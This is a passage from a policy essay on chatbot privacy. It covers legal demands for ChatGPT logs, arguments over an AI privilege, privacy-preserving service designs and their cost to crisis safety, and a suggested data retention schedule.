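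The ID images leaked from Discord came from people who had appealed against an age decision, and Biometric Update points out that the firm running Discord's age checks was not the source. An operator can delete every selfie within seconds and still have thousands of passport images in its support inbox, because people whom the software misjudges send their documents to support staff. The operator should handle appeals in the same system as the original check and automatically remove ID images from support messages.

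In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files exposed online from Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) includes Persona's reply that this was an isolated test environment and that no personal data leaked. If so, the files revealed something about how Persona's checks work without identifying anyone who had taken them.

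### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement, and Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the order covered even temporary chats. OpenAI therefore had to keep the chatbot's side of deleted conversations unrelated to the lawsuit, including any about sensitive matters such as abortion.

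The order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to continue saving chats as of 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) lists an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the saved data dates from April to September 2025. A chat that an American deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist.

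The newspapers also obtained a sample of 20 million consumer chats. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the chats, but a user's story can still reveal who they are. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to the legal news site Mondaq, he considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people on a wiretapped phone call, partly because OpenAI keeps their conversations in the normal course of business. Operators that don't want to hand over conversations therefore have a good reason not to keep them.

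### Warrants and searched phones

OpenAI requires US agencies to present a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent before it discloses user data, except in emergencies (OpenAI, 2025). The table combines its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with newer figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
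| For names, email addresses, payment details and similar data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For conversations and files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Government requests for conversations rose elevenfold in 18 months but are still rare. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million weekly users. These figures exclude US national security requests, which the company is allowed to report only in broad ranges. By 2026, agencies were asking for identifying details about four times as often as for conversations, so an operator that collects names should expect requests for them.

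A prompt can lead investigators to the person who wrote it. According to heise online's *Precedent*, a suspect in a darknet investigation had revealed some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from Star Trek. In a 2025 warrant, the US Department of Homeland Security used those prompts to demand the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data from OpenAI.

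Heise calls this a "reverse" request, but Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, thinks the warrant was properly limited to one specific user. A true reverse warrant covers everyone who typed a particular question. In a state that bans abortion, the police could use one to identify every user who had asked where to get abortion pills. Logging out would give those users limited protection, because the operator might still have their IP addresses.

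Police can often get chatbot logs without going to the operator. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reviewed public records and local news for *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* and found 12 court cases in two years that cited such logs. A defence lawyer told them that police often get the chats because suspects agree to a search of their phones. One student in Missouri had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know that he had smashed up cars. He let officers look through his phone and later pleaded guilty.

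People who sue can also expose their own private conversations. After a teenager accused social media companies of harming his mental health, the companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations on the public record, including his questions about his father. He was 15 when an article about the case appeared.

Users can't object to a request for their data if they don't know about it. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data in a civil case, where notice is legally possible and appropriate, but it can't notify someone who was logged out and left no contact address.

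### Whether conversations with AI should be privileged

A legal privilege keeps certain communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of court. Sam Altman argues that conversations with AI deserve the same protection because people now ask it the questions they would ask a doctor or a lawyer. The argument is strongest for people who can't afford a therapist, since what they tell a chatbot about their depression isn't privileged, but would be if they told a psychotherapist.

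The law professor Ira Robbins opposes the idea in *Against an AI Privilege*. Robbins argues that existing privileges protect trusting relationships with people who have an enforceable duty of secrecy, whereas a chatbot has no licence to lose for revealing what it is told. Existing privileges also require that the person was seeking the kind of help the privilege covers, and that the public benefit outweighs the lost evidence. Robbins adds that people already confide in services without a privilege, so nobody has shown that they need one. This last point is weaker than it looks, because many of these people, like the 15-year-old, probably don't realise that a court could read what they type.

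A broad privilege would also protect people who don't deserve it. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a tyre salesman who asked ChatGPT, during a lawsuit, whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. His opponent used the conversation as evidence of tampering, and the judge ordered the salesman to pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* warns that people could route incriminating material through a chatbot just to hide it. It also argues that keeping chats from a court is hard to justify when the company may use them for training or advertising.

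OpenAI has its own interest in whether chats become legally privileged. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the law professor Peter Swire says that companies always prefer rules that shield them from liability. In the suicide and Tumbler Ridge suits, the conversations are central evidence about what ChatGPT did. A bereaved family could presumably waive a privilege that belonged only to the user, but if OpenAI could claim it too, the family might never see the logs.

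Courts have so far protected some chatbot conversations about lawsuits, but have not created a general privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors use about 31 documents recording exchanges in which Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, had used Claude to prepare defence strategies. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, and that Anthropic's privacy policy left Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He also refused to treat the documents as "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them.

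Other judges have applied work-product protection more broadly. In *Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts protected the AI-assisted preparation of people representing themselves, according to the law firm Akin Gump. In June 2026, a Texas judge protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations, and a New York judge quashed a subpoena for another litigant's entire account, according to the law firm Jones Walker. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Texas litigant still had to disclose which of the other side's documents had been entered into ChatGPT. None of these rulings would help someone who had told a chatbot about an overdose two years before a custody dispute.

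An Arizona House committee approved a bill to keep private chatbot conversations out of court, according to News From The States. But the law firm Ifrah Law points out that a state privilege would not apply in federal criminal cases. Robbins would prefer a confidentiality law for sensitive uses such as crisis support, with limits on storage and reuse and a narrow, court-supervised exception for emergencies. I think that is the better starting point, although in an emergency such as an overdose, the judge would have to review the disclosure after it was made. Such a law could also stop an ex-husband from obtaining a woman's crisis conversations in a custody case while leaving them available in a suit against the operator.

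### What each protective design costs in safety

An operator can also make conversations harder to obtain by changing how the service works. The table shows what each design still allows when a user is in crisis.

| Design | Who can detect a crisis | Who can respond | Can a regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out or temporary chat | The operator, until it deletes the text | The chatbot, and staff if the user has an account | Yes, with test chats and access to the logs |
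| Age record kept apart from chats | The operator | Everyone who could before | Yes, by inspecting both databases |
| Immediate deletion | The operator's software, during the session | The chatbot, and staff who join in time | Partly, since hidden copies are hard to rule out |
| Middleman that hides the address | The operator, from the text | The chatbot, but no ambulance unless the user gives a location | Partly, since the two companies could secretly compare logs |
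| Sealed hardware | Software inside it | The chatbot, and staff if a passage leaves the hardware | Yes for the software, but not for real conversations |
| End-to-end encrypted assistant | The user's device, or the system that runs the model | The chatbot, and people the user contacts | Depends on where the model runs |
| Model on the user's device | The device | The device, and people the user contacts | Only the version the developer released |

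Logged-out and temporary chats protect against different people. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, which helps if a husband or police officer looks through the user's phone. But OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to delete it, and if the user was logged in, it is still linked to their account. A logged-out chat isn't linked to an account, so the operator can't check on the user the next day.

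**Keeping age records separate from chats** barely reduces safety. The age-check system sends the chat system only "over 18" and a random number, and neither system keeps a list connecting that number to a selfie or an identity document. Someone who steals the chats then doesn't get users' passports too. If such a list exists, a court can order the operator to use it to identify a user.

Immediate deletion prevents staff from reviewing a crisis that the software missed. A bereaved family could also lose the evidence of what the chatbot said. Deletion also does not fully protect conversations from courts. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve user data that its servers had held only briefly in memory.

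**A relay** lets the operator read a user's messages without learning the user's IP address. The user's app encrypts each message so that only the operator can read it, then sends it to a relay run by another company. That company can see the IP address but not the text, and its relay forwards the message from its own address. Apple hides the IP addresses of people who use ChatGPT through Siri without an account. The operator can no longer use the address to choose a helpline, but the app can choose one from the phone's region setting. In an emergency, the police would have to get records from both companies, and the relay company may have none.

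**Sealed hardware**, or a trusted execution environment, lets the operator run a model without being able to read the conversation. The processor encrypts its memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The user's app compares that fingerprint with a published one and sends the message only if they match. A crisis detector can run inside the hardware, but the International Center for Law & Economics notes that anything sent out for human safety review, memory or external tools may become readable again. OpenAI's Trusted Contact depends on human reviewers, so it would need to send them data from inside the hardware.

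A regulator could run thousands of test conversations on the published software and know that users get the same version, which is a better check than is possible with most ordinary chatbots. But researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted secrets from such processors, so the protection isn't absolute.

**End-to-end encryption** is a confusing label for a chatbot. In a messaging app, only the people talking can decrypt the messages, but a chatbot's model is itself at the other end, so the computer running it has to decrypt each question to answer it. Proton's assistant Lumo encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user can unlock, but its servers still process each new message in readable form. The servers could detect a crisis as it happened, but staff could not read the saved chat later. An operator that doesn't want readable messages exposed on its servers has to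 run the model in sealed hardware or on the user's device.

**A model on the user's own device** reveals nothing to the operator and can work without a connection. But a model small enough for a phone is less capable than one in a data centre, so its answers in a crisis may be worse. Users can disable its safeguards, and the developer can't fix a dangerous fault until users install an update. The police can still read any history stored on the phone.

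Designs that hide conversations from staff are riskiest when a user plans to hurt somebody else. If ChatGPT had run in sealed hardware that let no conversations out, nobody at OpenAI could have read those on the account it banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Much of the useful help for people at risk of harming themselves works with their consent and without a person reading their conversations. A service for sexual health, abuse or suicidal thoughts can therefore justify stronger privacy than a general chatbot that might also help someone plan an attack.

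### A detector that reports to nobody

A small program on the phone can check each message for signs of a crisis before the app encrypts it. If it finds any, the app shows a card with a helpline and a safety plan, and offers to draft a text to a friend from the user's contacts. It can also schedule a later check-in as an ordinary phone reminder, so the operator doesn't need the user's phone number. Nothing reaches the operator unless the user chooses to send it. Apple already does something similar on children's iPhones, which blur nude images and offer help without notifying Apple.

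This kind of detector can be much more sensitive than one that alerts people. Suppose a service has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It shows the card to 1,425 people who need it and about 20,000 who don't, which is a small nuisance to them. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each flagged case instead, the service would need about 45 full-time reviewers.

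The operator can estimate how often the cards appear without learning who saw one. Once a month, each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether it showed a card that week, and on tails it tosses again and reports yes or no at random. If a share *p* of phones showed a card, the share reporting yes will be about

*p*/2 + 1/4.

In the example, *p* is 2.1%, so about 26% of phones report yes. With a million phones, the operator can estimate *p* to within about 0.2 percentage points. But a phone that reports yes has only about a 6% chance of having shown a card. A regulator could use these totals alongside test messages to notice if an update had broken the detector.

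But the totals wouldn't show which people the detector had missed, and a user can dismiss the card. Someone planning an attack would see only a helpline number. Governments might also order operators to make the detector report people. Critics raised a similar fear about Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse images, which the company abandoned in 2022.

### A retention schedule for a small service

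Suppose a service answers questions about sex, drugs, abuse and suicidal thoughts. Accounts are optional, everyone gets the same careful version, and users prove their age only for one adult feature. It could use this schedule:

| Item | How long the service keeps it | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Age result, "over 18" | One session, or until the account closes or goes unused for a year | Explaining a disputed result later |
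| Selfie | Until the software gives an estimate, and at most one minute | Re-examining the picture after a mistake |
| Contact number | Until the second check-in or third failed attempt, and at most 14 days | Reaching the user in a later crisis |
| Flagged passage | 72 hours if reviewers take no action, 30 days if they do | Noticing a decline over several months |
| Ordinary chat | 24 hours, unless the user saves it | Investigating late complaints |

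The one-minute limit on storing selfies greatly reduces the number a leak could expose. Discord told users in a British test that Persona would store their information for up to seven days, Biometric Update reports. At 1,000 checks a day, a thief could find about 7,000 selfies under the seven-day limit, but usually no more than one or two under the one-minute limit.

The service should store phone numbers and flagged passages separately from each other and from ordinary chats. Passages about suicide would do the most damage if exposed, so only the reviewers on duty should be able to open them. If the service falls under Adam's Law, it must keep self-harm records for at least three years. Those records need a separate encrypted store, which should not include European users' records.

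If someone has used the service for two years, the 24-hour limit on ordinary chats means that a warrant for their account reaches only one day of conversation, plus anything they chose to save. The service should encrypt saved chats with a key that only the user holds, and warn that losing the key means losing the chats. It also has to deal with backups, which it can do by encrypting each day's chats with a new key and destroying that key when the 24 hours are up, so that any copies become unreadable.

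The deletion schedule needs an exception for legal demands. Anthropic explains that US agencies can ask an operator to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other legal authority. The service should be able to freeze one account without keeping everyone else's conversations, and should tell the account's user about the freeze when the law allows. It should adopt the schedule before anyone sues, because a company that starts deleting chats after a lawsuit begins may be destroying evidence.
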